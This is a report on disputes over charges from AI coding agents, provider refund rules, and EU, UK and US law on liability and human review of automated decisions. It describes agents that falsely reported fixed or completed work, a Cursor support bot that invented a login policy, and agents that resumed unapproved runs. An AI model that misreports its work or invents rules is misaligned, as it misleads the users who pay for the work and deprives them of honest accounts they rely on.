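The largest reported refund is also the least certain. BestHub's *Burned $1400 in an Hour* describes a Cursor loop that spent $1,400 in an hour while a monthly spending cap was in place. According to this account, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, confirmed a full refund in the comments and promised stricter controls. BestHub republishes summaries of other people's articles and requires a sign-in to see the link to the original. The original thread does not appear in searches, so both the loss and the refund remain unconfirmed.

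Two other disputes concern agents that reported success when their work had failed. In *Charging for Agent Hallucinations*, a Cursor user objects to paying for code that didn't work and then for the agent's attempts to repair it. Smith, in *Urgent*, made a similar complaint in August 2026 about Antigravity, Google's agent-based coding tool. Smith had told two models in turn to test the code before delivering it, but for three hours both kept reporting that they had fixed the fault.

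The table relies on the users' own accounts, except for the $1,400 story, which is second-hand. The only fault a provider confirmed is the one behind the lunch-hour run.

| Dispute | What the user asked for | Who answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor loop, $1,400 | Not recorded | Reportedly the chief executive | Full refund reported, unconfirmed |
| Cursor agent errors, $66.90 | A refund and review by a human manager | Support, then other forum members | Support called the charges valid, and the user left Cursor |
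| Cursor run during lunch, 24.1 million tokens | Return of the tokens | "Sam", by email | Refused twice |
| Google AI Studio app, June 2026, amount not given | A review and a waiver of the charges | Cloud Support, which sent the user to a forum | No reply recorded |
| Antigravity, August 2026, all paid credits | An audit of the chats, return of the credits and a review of how the models follow instructions | Forum members whose role is unclear | Advice to file a ticket, no refund recorded |
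| Google Deep Research, €138 above an €8 cap | A full waiver | A billing representative, by chat and video call | Partial reduction, with about €18 left to pay |
| Codex loop, just under $500 | A refund | A support chatbot | No refund |

These cases are a poor guide to how often providers refund money, because people who get a refund without trouble have little reason to write about it.

The $66.90 dispute was about who should pay for the loop. The user accepted that models make mistakes, but pointed out that Cursor had built the loop without a guard against repetition and earned money while it ran. Another forum member replied that every token uses real computing power, and asked who would decide whether an agent had made a reasonable attempt or had departed from the agreed plan. This member argued that nobody could judge such claims one by one at Cursor's scale.

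That objection is serious when the complaint is about code quality, but much weaker when the records show a specific malfunction. In *Infinite Loop Bug Caused Unintended Charges* (2025), a Cursor user reports that the agent repeated one sentence more than 600 times in each of four attempts, at a cost of about $3. A program could detect such repetition. The forum team suggested an update and referred the user to the billing address, and the thread closed without an outcome.

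Even proof of a malfunction may not get a user a refund. In the lunch-hour case, Cursor's forum team found the request and accepted the blame, but "Sam" replied that the company owes its model providers the money whatever caused the usage.

Providers have been more willing to refund errors in their own billing. In the Cursor forum thread *On-demand usage limit is not respected*, a reply shows an invoice on which the company absorbed the excess when a user with a $40 limit ran up $47.29. Willison reported that Cursor also offered refunds for unexpected usage between 16 June and 4 July 2025, after a confusing price change. Replit's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap* describes automatic refunds for a pricing error on 11 July that year. The companies could identify these charges from billing records, without judging anyone's code.

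A user is therefore better off describing the problem as a billing error if the evidence supports it. In the $66.90 dispute, the dashboard had labelled the usage "Included in Pro", but support treated it as an extra charge. Even the forum member who opposed a refund called this the strongest part of the case.

### Published refund rules and support routes

According to Cursor's *Refunds*, the company may refund an individual subscription payment within 14 days if the customer hasn't used the plan in that period, but it does not refund extra usage already consumed. Replit's *Billing and refunds* also rules out refunds for consumed agent usage because the computing has already happened, which is the same reason "Sam" gave.

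OpenAI may refund unused credits after a confirmed service failure. For used credits, it considers only verified billing corrections and confirmed unauthorised use, unless the law or a contract requires more. Once a runaway loop has used credits, the refund rule for service failures no longer covers them.

Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* covers subscriptions, not usage that developers buy through the API. It has no separate rule for failed runs. Google's entry in the table below is based only on what the users reported.

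| Provider | Are failed iterations charged? | Who decides on a refund | Can the user reach a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Yes, with no refund for consumed extra usage | Support, by email | Staff answer on the forum but have no access to billing |
| OpenAI, Codex credits | Yes, with the two exceptions for used credits | Support, on request | Albergotti reached nobody until he contacted the press office |
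| Replit | Yes, and paid modes also charge for planning that changes no code | Support | Replit gives a contact route but doesn't promise a human reply |
| Anthropic, Claude plans | No separate rule, and payments are generally non-refundable | A messenger checks eligibility through prompts | Eligible customers complete the refund in the messenger, and customers who can't log in can email the support team |
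| Google | Yes, in the reported cases | Billing support | One user had a video call, another got a referral to a forum |

According to OpenAI's *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription?*, the company's chat also automatically shows customers a summary of their refund eligibility before connecting them to a representative. The open-source project Albumentations (2026) describes spending about a day trying every channel it could find to reach a human at OpenAI about a promotion that failed to activate. An email signed "Mayumi, OpenAI Support" arrived in the following days, but the project couldn't tell which attempt had prompted it.

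None of these published routes offers compensation for lost time. In *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a Replit user asked for such compensation after an agent's bug left an app showing a white screen for three days. The user reports that Replit pointed to the billing page.

Cursor asks for the account's email address, the amount and date of the charge, the invoice number and a short description. Replit also asks for the payment ID, which begins with "pi_". The user should add the request ID, the time of the run and the documented behaviour the run departed from. A complaint about the lunch-hour run could read: "At 12:28 on 1 July, the agent resumed while its question was unanswered and used 24.1 million tokens. Your forum team has confirmed the bug. Please return the tokens, and have a person review any refusal."

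Disputing the charge with the bank instead may make it harder to settle with the provider. Cursor warns that a chargeback, in which the bank takes back a card payment, could affect the account's status, and Replit warns that it can lock the account. Anthropic and OpenAI don't issue refunds while a bank dispute is pending. A user who needs the account for work should export the project before disputing the charge.

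### A support bot that invented a policy

Like the run that prompted it, a complaint can fail because a model's output settles the matter and no person checks it. In April 2025, Cursor users found that switching between devices logged them out. When they wrote to support, "Sam" replied that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). According to eWeek, the email said that a subscription covered one device as a "core security feature".

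Cursor had no such policy, and "Sam" was a bot. The users had reported a real fault, and the bot had told them nothing was wrong. A person who knew the company's rules could have corrected the answer before it went out. Instead, users had to correct it in public posts, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Truell then acknowledged the error on Reddit and apologised.

Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes The Register's report that Cursor refunded the developer who had raised the problem and fixed the logouts, which appeared to come from a timing fault on slow connections. Truell said that Cursor now labelled AI replies to support emails, but the company still used AI-assisted replies as the first filter.

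Later complaints suggest that labels did not solve the problem. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, a user says that "Sam" promised to connect them with a human, but they then heard nothing. Staff stepped in after customers posted on the forum, and at least one person who had bought a yearly plan by mistake got a refund. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a customer disputing more than $2,000 describes a loop of automated or templated replies, and another says that a "Billing Support Executive" cited a clause that doesn't exist. Nobody has confirmed either account. The lunch-hour user's emails were also signed "Sam", and the thread doesn't show whether a person wrote them.

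Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a review either. Cursor's forum team understood the evidence about the lunch-hour run but could not change the bill. Google's representative took a video call, then told the customer that the system allowed no larger refund. In August 2026, a customer used the forum thread *How do I contact human support for Cursor?* to ask for a human to review an automated refusal to refund an unused annual renewal. The customer claimed to qualify under Cursor's rules. A Cursor employee replied that the company could not grant refunds outside its policy, but did not say whether this request fell within it.

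## Refunds and damages under contract, consumer and liability law

A user whom customer support has refused a refund may still have a claim, because a court looks beyond the company's refund policy to the whole contract and any law that overrides it. The result depends on who had a duty to prevent the error, which losses can be recovered and who has to prove what.

| | Billing loop | Corrupted migration |
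|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Rereads the same receipts for nine hours instead of sorting them | Damages records while moving them, then reports that the move is complete |
| Private user | A parent with household receipts, charged €300 | A parent moving the family's photographs to a new program |
| Business user | The online shop with its supplier receipts, charged €300 | The online shop moving 4,000 customer addresses, then deleting the old columns |
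| Main loss | The charge | The data and the cost of dealing with the consequences |

The parent and the shop have very different rights, even if they use the same agent at the same price. Under EU and UK law, a consumer is broadly a person acting outside their trade, business or profession. A freelance programmer who uses the agent for client work is therefore normally a business customer, even on a personal subscription.

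### What the contract leaves the customer to pay

Software contracts commonly contain four clauses that matter here.

| Clause | Effect on the billing loop | Effect on the migration |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is responsible for the agent's actions | The provider can argue that the user should have set a limit | The provider can argue that the shop should have checked the new table before deleting the old columns |
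| The customer pays for usage as it occurs | The charge stands unless the provider measured or priced it wrongly | Little effect |
| The provider doesn't guarantee correct output | Useless work is not in itself a breach | A false report of completion is not in itself a breach |
| The provider's liability has a ceiling | Little effect, because the claim is small | The shop may lose most of its claim |

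The first clause may be getting stricter. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), reports that one of the biggest builders of agents, which it doesn't name, now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That phrase alone doesn't show what exceptions the contract contains or whether a court would fully enforce it.

The liability cap can matter more than who was at fault. Suppose the shop pays $200 a month, the contract limits liability to twelve months' fees, and the corrupted addresses cost $15,000 in repairs and repeat deliveries. Even if the shop proves that the provider was entirely to blame, it can recover only $2,400, or 16% of its loss.

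A business customer therefore has a better chance of recovering money when the provider has broken a specific promise. If the provider agreed in the contract to stop usage at a spending cap of €50 and the loop runs up €300, the shop can claim the €250 difference without proving that the agent's work was poor. It normally has to prove the promise, the breach and the loss, and the exported usage records can help it do so.

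Larger customers may be able to negotiate. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, advises companies to require contract terms on security, logging, notice of incidents and liability. For the migration, the shop could ask for a higher cap on liability for data loss and a requirement that the vendor keep the run's records for a year. A customer who signs up online with a credit card usually cannot negotiate.

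A contract between the provider and the shop doesn't reduce what the shop owes its customers. If a parcel goes to a corrupted address, the buyer can still demand delivery or a refund from the shop. The shop also can't treat its AI agent as a separate wrongdoer. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

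### Moffatt v. Air Canada and false statements by software

The best-known decision on this point concerns Air Canada's chatbot. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow passengers to apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

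In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot produced it, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answer was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

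Cursor's invented login policy is a close parallel. A user who bought a second subscription because "Sam" said each one covered a single device would have relied on a company's false statement about its own rules. A loss that a court would compensate would be harder to show if the user had only lost time.

An agent's false report of completion is less like the facts of Moffatt, because the airline knew its own fare rules, whereas an agent reports on work inside the customer's systems, usually under terms warning that its output may be wrong. A court might also expect a business to test a database before deleting the original. The shop's argument would be stronger if the provider had advertised that the agent verifies its work, because the shop could then rely on the company's own statement as well as the agent's report.

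The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada. Dickinson Wright predicts that US courts will reach the same result.

### The billing loop in EU and UK consumer law

For the parent charged €300, the main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, usually called the Digital Content Directive. It sets common rules for contracts in which traders supply digital content or services to consumers. Each member state implements it through its own legislation, so the parent would rely on the national version.

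The trader's service must conform to the contract, which means it must do what the contract promises and, under the directive's objective test, have the qualities that are normal for such a service and that a consumer can reasonably expect. The parent would argue that a paid agent should notice when it has read the same receipts hundreds of times. The provider would reply that all current agents sometimes fail and that it disclosed this. No provision mentions loops, so a court would have to decide what consumers can reasonably expect. A product page that promises unattended work would help the parent's case.

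Better Regulation's *Remedies for lack of conformity* (2019) reproduces Article 14, which provides three remedies:

1. Correction comes first. The provider has to bring the service into conformity unless this is impossible or disproportionately expensive. It could repair the fault and sort the receipts again at its own cost.
2. A price reduction is available if, for example, correction is impossible or the provider fails to carry it out within a reasonable time. The reduction reflects how much less the service was worth than it should have been.
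3. Termination is available in the same circumstances, unless the fault is minor. The trader has to prove that it is minor.

Price reduction is the best remedy for the loop. Under the directive, the reduction is based on the value of what the consumer received compared with the value of a conforming service, so a provider can't answer the claim by pointing to what the computing cost. If nine hours of rereading produced nothing, the parent can argue for a reduction close to €300. If the agent sorted a third of the receipts before it got stuck, the reduction should be smaller.

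If a fault appears during a contract for continuous supply, such as a subscription, the directive requires the provider to prove that the service conformed. The parent still has to show that there is a fault, and has to cooperate, within reason, if the provider wants to check whether the parent's own computer caused it. Contract terms can't remove these rights, so a term that bars refunds for consumed usage doesn't defeat a valid claim.

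*Digital content and services*, a guide from Finland's European Consumer Centre, lists compensation for further harm among the questions that the directive leaves to national law. A parent who missed a tax deadline because the receipts were unsorted would need to claim compensation under that law.

The United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015 treats digital content and services separately, and a cloud agent has features of both. Its classification affects the parent's remedy and the burden of proof.

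| | Agent as digital content | Agent as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's duty | Satisfactory quality, fitness for purpose and a match with the description | Reasonable care and skill |
| First remedy | Repair or replacement | Repeat performance |
| Next remedy | A price reduction, up to the full price | A price reduction, up to the full price |
| Proof | The law presumes that a fault appearing within six months was there at supply | The consumer has to prove a lack of reasonable care and skill |

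Most consumers would prefer the left-hand column. The parent could point to the app and its advertised functions, while the provider could describe each run as a service performed on request. A loop with no check for repetition would be some evidence of poor care, so the claim could succeed in either category.

The Act also covers the lost photographs. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and the trader would have prevented this by using reasonable care and skill, the consumer can ask the trader to repair the damage or pay compensation. The shop has none of these consumer rights and must rely on its contract and the general law, which lets UK courts strike down some unreasonable exclusions in a provider's standard terms.

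### The corrupted migration in EU product liability law

In the EU, a claim for the photographs may soon need no proof of carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes a manufacturer liable for damage that a defective product causes, regardless of fault, and its definition of a product now includes software. The explanatory recitals, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), confirm that this covers AI systems and software accessed through the cloud.

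The new rules cover products, including AI agents, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, the date given in a correction of May 2026. The 1985 directive still covers damage from products marketed earlier, but its definition of a product left legal uncertainty about new technologies.

It can be hard to place an agent before or after that date, because vendors update agents every few weeks. Under the recitals, software counts as newly marketed when an update substantially modifies it. If no specific safety rule applies, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. An update that lets an agent delete files without asking might qualify, while one that only adds a better model under the same controls might not.

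The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. In the table, every loss results from a corrupted migration.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The shop's customer table | No. The shop is a company and uses the data professionally |
| A self-employed photographer's archive, containing both client work and family pictures | No, if the same data have any professional use |
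| A parent's family photographs, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| The same photographs, with a free backup | Usually no, because the parent has no material loss |
| A laptop for both work and private use, which the run damages beyond repair | Yes. The exclusion covers only property used exclusively for work |
| €40 that a shop customer spends on a replacement gift after a parcel goes astray | No. This is purely economic loss |

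The directive protects physical property used for both private and professional purposes, but not data used for both. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. It will exclude many users of coding agents, who often keep private and paid work on the same machine. The directive also doesn't cover the unnecessary charges from the billing loop, because they are purely economic loss.

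Even the parent may recover little. The directive covers material losses, such as a data-recovery firm's bill, but it covers distress over losing irreplaceable pictures only if national law allows compensation for it.

The parent has to prove that the agent was defective, that the damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. An agent that only fails to finish the move is unfit for its purpose, which is a matter for contract law, while one that ruins the originals is much closer to having a safety defect.

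Several rules make the proof easier:

- If the parent presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs of the run. If the provider fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A folder of unreadable photographs after a routine move might be comparable.
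- If proof remains excessively difficult for technical reasons, the parent needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals specify that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works.

The provider can rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that the disk was already failing. It can't rely on a contract term that excludes or caps its liability, and a warning that the agent makes mistakes isn't enough to make a defective product safe. The provider also can't avoid liability for defective software under its control by proving that the defect arose after the sale.

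A provider may still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be hard to argue about false completion in general, because many researchers have measured it. A narrower defence is the user's own fault, which can reduce or remove compensation. The recitals mention a person who negligently fails to install updates. A court might reason similarly about a parent who turned off every approval prompt and kept no copy, although the provider may have made those settings the default.

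Liability is less clear when the agent writes a migration program and the user runs it. The recitals exclude information, including "the mere source code of software", from the definition of a product, so the provider could argue that it supplied only text. That argument is weaker if the agent also ran the program, because the provider's software then carried out the damaging action.

If one company's harness uses another company's defective model, both companies may be liable, and the parent may be able to claim the full amount from either. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the parent can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The parent has to sue within three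 years of learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and in most cases also within ten years of the product reaching the market.

### The transaction-error rule and card disputes in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on liability for agents, according to Dickinson Wright, so users must rely on older, more general law. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the transaction. If an agent buys €300 of extra credits through an account that the user authorised, the user therefore can't cancel the purchase just because no person reviewed it.

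Section 10 contains an exception for some errors. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system can avoid the transaction if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual also has to:

1. notify the other party promptly after learning of the error
2. take reasonable steps to return what they received, or follow instructions to destroy it
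3. not have used it or gained any benefit from it.

Suppose the parent types 500 instead of 50 on a page that sells credits, and the page completes the order without a confirmation step. If the parent reports the mistake at once and leaves the credits unspent, section 10 fits the case well. The seller can't remove this protection by contract, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

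The exception fits the billing loop poorly because the provider's agent, not the parent, made the error, and the loop has already used the credits. The parent could argue that useless work brought no benefit, but the exception also requires that the individual hasn't used what they received. It is also doubtful that the exception covers a mistake by the parent's own agent in a purchase from someone else's website, because it refers to an individual's error. The shop can't use the exception at all because it is a company. Where the exception doesn't apply, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and other law, including the law of mistake. States can alter the model text, so a user has to check the local version.

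A card dispute may be quicker. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a consumer can challenge a credit-card charge in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The card issuer must then investigate and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. The Act covers charges the consumer didn't authorise and services the seller didn't deliver as agreed.

A parent who switched on automatic credit purchases probably authorised the charges, so a better ground for disputing them is that the provider broke a specific term, such as a spending cap. If the complaint is only that the work was poor, the provider can respond with logs showing that it delivered the tokens. These dispute rights mainly protect personal and household credit, so the shop may have only the card network's own procedures. A user who disputes a charge can also lose access to the account,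 as the previous section explained.

Liability is less clear when an agent moves money out of a bank account. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some US banks hold customers responsible for transactions made by agents the customers gave access to. When a senator asked who should bear the loss, the Treasury nominee, Rebekah Jurata, declined to take a definite position.

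For the corrupted migration, the shop would start with the contract and its liability ceiling. It could also claim that the provider negligently released an agent known to falsely report tasks as complete. US courts often refuse such claims when the loss is purely financial and the parties have a contract. Dickinson Wright points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. That ruling didn't establish liability, and the case arose from a boy's death, not from lost business data.

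### What the AI AGENT Act would change

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The bill creates no rights unless it becomes law.

The bill covers agents that act for a user on large online platforms, for example by shopping or managing an account. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would require them to follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and record their actions as they occur. Providers couldn't remove these duties by contract, which would weaken a clause making the customer solely responsible.

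Neither of the two cases fits comfortably within the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. An agent that sorts receipts on the parent's computer or edits the shop's own database isn't acting on such a platform. An agent that moves photographs between accounts on a large social network might be.

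Even where the bill applied, it wouldn't divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

The June draft would let users complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which could seek penalties and count each affected user as a separate violation. It would not give users a right to sue for compensation, but it would give them a right to see the agent's records on request, which could help them prove a claim under a contract or another law.

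Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a second proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill could expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack other systems. The bill would probably not cover an agent that wastes its user's money or corrupts a database it had permission to edit.

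## The legal right to have a person review an automated decision

A job applicant rejected by an agent pipeline has usually paid nothing and lost no data, so contract and liability law offer little help. But data protection law can require the firm to have a person review the decision. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides this right, though it doesn't cover most continue-or-stop decisions.

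### The test in Article 22

According to the text in The DPO Centre's *Article 22*, people have the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

1. It is a decision about an individual.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate somebody.
3. It has legal effects on that individual or affects them in a similarly significant way.

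A legal effect changes somebody's rights, for example by refusing a benefit that the law grants or by cancelling a contract. The GDPR doesn't define a "similarly significant" effect, but its recitals give two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

A firm can't get around the second condition by having an employee click "confirm". In a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but it didn't convince the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The four conditions for human review set out earlier are a fair guide to what a firm would have to prove.

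Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR forbids the automated decisions it covers or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, pointed out that the choice has far-reaching consequences for both firms and the people they make decisions about. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that Article 22 forbids these decisions. The prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions*. A firm therefore needs to qualify for an exception before it starts a pipeline that makes such decisions.

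There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records in a disability claim.

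When a law authorises an automated decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. PANELFIT, a guide to data protection in research, says in *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* that these safeguards should include at least the same three rights. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, says only that safeguards "may include" human intervention. A benefits claimant should therefore check the statute behind the decision as well as the GDPR.

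PANELFIT also explains that the intervention requires a reviewer with the authority and ability to change the decision. The reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. An employee who runs the same model again and forwards its answer would not meet this standard.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest amounts to more than human intervention or a general objection to the outcome. Suppose an agent misreads an applicant's parental leave as unemployment and rejects them. A reviewer could look at the file, agree and send the same rejection letter. If Sarra is right, the firm must also respond to the applicant's argument about the leave.

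### Three pipelines under the test

| | A coding agent stops too early | A provider suspends an account after a runaway loop | A benefits or hiring pipeline stops at "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a decision about an individual? | No, it concerns the state of a task | Yes for a person's account, no for a company's | Yes |
| Is it solely automated? | Often | Yes, if nobody reviews the suspension | Yes, if the rejection goes out unreviewed |
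| Is the effect legal or similarly significant? | Not normally | It depends on what the person loses, and for how long | Yes |
| Does Article 22 apply? | Normally not | Arguable | Yes, unless a person really decides |

The coding agent that labels its run "finished" while the login test still fails has made a mistake about software. The developer's name may appear in the log, but the label doesn't determine anything about the developer. If an employer's payroll program automatically withheld a contractor's fee whenever a run was labeled a failure, the withholding would be a decision about a person, and Article 22 could apply to it.

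The account suspension is harder to classify. Suppose an agent resumes overnight and sends thousands of requests, and the provider's abuse detection suspends the account without human review. If the account belongs to the online shop's company, the company has no rights under the GDPR, which protects only people. The GDPR does cover a freelance programmer, even when working. Losing access for an afternoon probably isn't significant enough, but losing a main working tool for three weeks, along with prepaid credits, might be. Permanent closure is the strongest case because it ends a contract.

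The provider would probably argue that the suspension was necessary for the contract. This is convincing for the first few minutes, since waiting for an employee would let the loop run up a larger bill, but much less so two weeks later, when the customer has written in and someone has had time to review the suspension. Even if the exception for contractual necessity applies, the customer can ask for human intervention.

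People who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers, have stronger protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must implement by 2 December 2026, requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, describes the directive's rules on human review as additional to the GDPR's. The directive's rules don't help a programmer whose AI provider has closed their account, because the programmer is the provider's customer.

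Article 22 was written for systems like benefits or hiring pipelines. Suppose a housing office uses an agent to collect a claimant's documents and an evaluator to judge whether they prove entitlement. If the evaluator returns "reject", the run ends and the harness sends a letter. If the agent never opened the attachment with the claimant's payslips, the claimant loses their rent money because the agent's work was wrongly treated as complete. A turn cap can cause the same loss. If the run reaches the cap before the agent finds the payslips, and the developer has set the default to "not proven", the claim is in effect refused.

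Hiring firms may qualify for an exception. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that a firm with an exceptionally large number of applications may need automated shortlisting before it can enter into a contract with anybody. A firm with 60,000 applicants might succeed with that argument, though one with 60 would struggle. A firm that did succeed would still owe every rejected applicant the three rights.

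### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

In many pipelines, a model produces a score or a verdict and somebody else acts on it, for example by sending a rejection. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) had to decide who had made the decision in such an arrangement.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

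The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Two of the three conditions listed above, which Verfassungsblog (2023) also sets out, caused little difficulty because the recitals give credit as an example and a computer produced the score. The dispute was about whether a score can be a "decision". On that question, the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, quotes the key finding in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

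Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but would owe the applicant nothing under these rules.

### What SCHUFA implies for a verdict inside a pipeline

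An evaluator's verdict on a job applicant resembles SCHUFA's score. If a model marks 700 of 1,000 applications "reject" and a recruiter looks through the list before the letters go out, the recruiter formally decides, but under the SCHUFA ruling the model's verdict may already be the decision. According to the National Law Review, it is enough that the score makes the person ineligible in practice, even if it doesn't lead to the refusal automatically.

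The Court set no percentage. If the recruiter reverses 7 of the 700 rejections, 99% stand, which is hard to distinguish from "almost all". If the recruiter reverses 140, 80% stand, and the firm can reasonably argue that a person decides.

As with approval prompts, however, a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show whether the person is checking. A firm could test this by hiding the verdict on a random sample of the applications the system rejected. If the recruiter rejects 99% of applications when the "reject" verdict is shown but only 75% of similar ones when it is hidden, the verdict is influencing the recruiter's decisions. No court has required such a test, but a firm that has run one has better evidence of whether its reviewers are checking than a firm that has only counted how often they agree with the system.

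A verdict can also amount to a rejection without being labeled one. If a model ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter reads only the first 50 files, the ranking alone has eliminated the other 950. By contrast, a verdict that sends an applicant to an interview with a person is unlikely to harm the applicant significantly.

The Court of Justice did not have to decide in SCHUFA whether its ruling also covers a pipeline run by a single company. The case involved two companies, and one of the Court's reasons was that neither would otherwise have to give the applicant a useful explanation. That reason is weaker when one firm runs the whole pipeline, because it has all the information. But the Court was also concerned that a firm could avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision into steps, and that concern applies equally within one company. A court would therefore probably extend the ruling to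 an in-house verdict.

Bristows notes that the ruling also brings firms that only generate a score within Article 22. A vendor that scores applicants on its own account may owe them the rights directly. If the vendor merely runs software on an employer's instructions, applicants still make their request to the employer.

In the housing office's pipeline, an evaluator that checks whether the agent has opened every attachment is judging the agent's work, while one that checks whether the payslips prove entitlement is judging the claim. Only the second evaluator's verdict is plausibly a "decision" under SCHUFA, but a mistake by the first can cause the refusal, so a reviewer needs to examine both.

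### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the firm has to explain

A person can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. The GDPR gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under Article 22, a phrase the Court interpreted in case C-203/22.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The monthly payment would have been €10, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information.

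The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A page of formulas would not be enough, because most people couldn't use it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

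In the housing case, an adequate answer might read: "Our system looked for proof of income for March to May. It found none and refused the claim. With payslips for those months, it would have approved the claim." The claimant can then point out that the payslips were attached.

When the evaluator is a language model, its written reason is generated text and may not identify what produced the verdict. The firm can check by changing only the fact that the reason cites, such as by adding the missing payslips, and running the evaluation again several times. If the verdict stays at "reject", the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

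Firms often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain automated decisions. The Court ruled that these firms must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is involved.

### Oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

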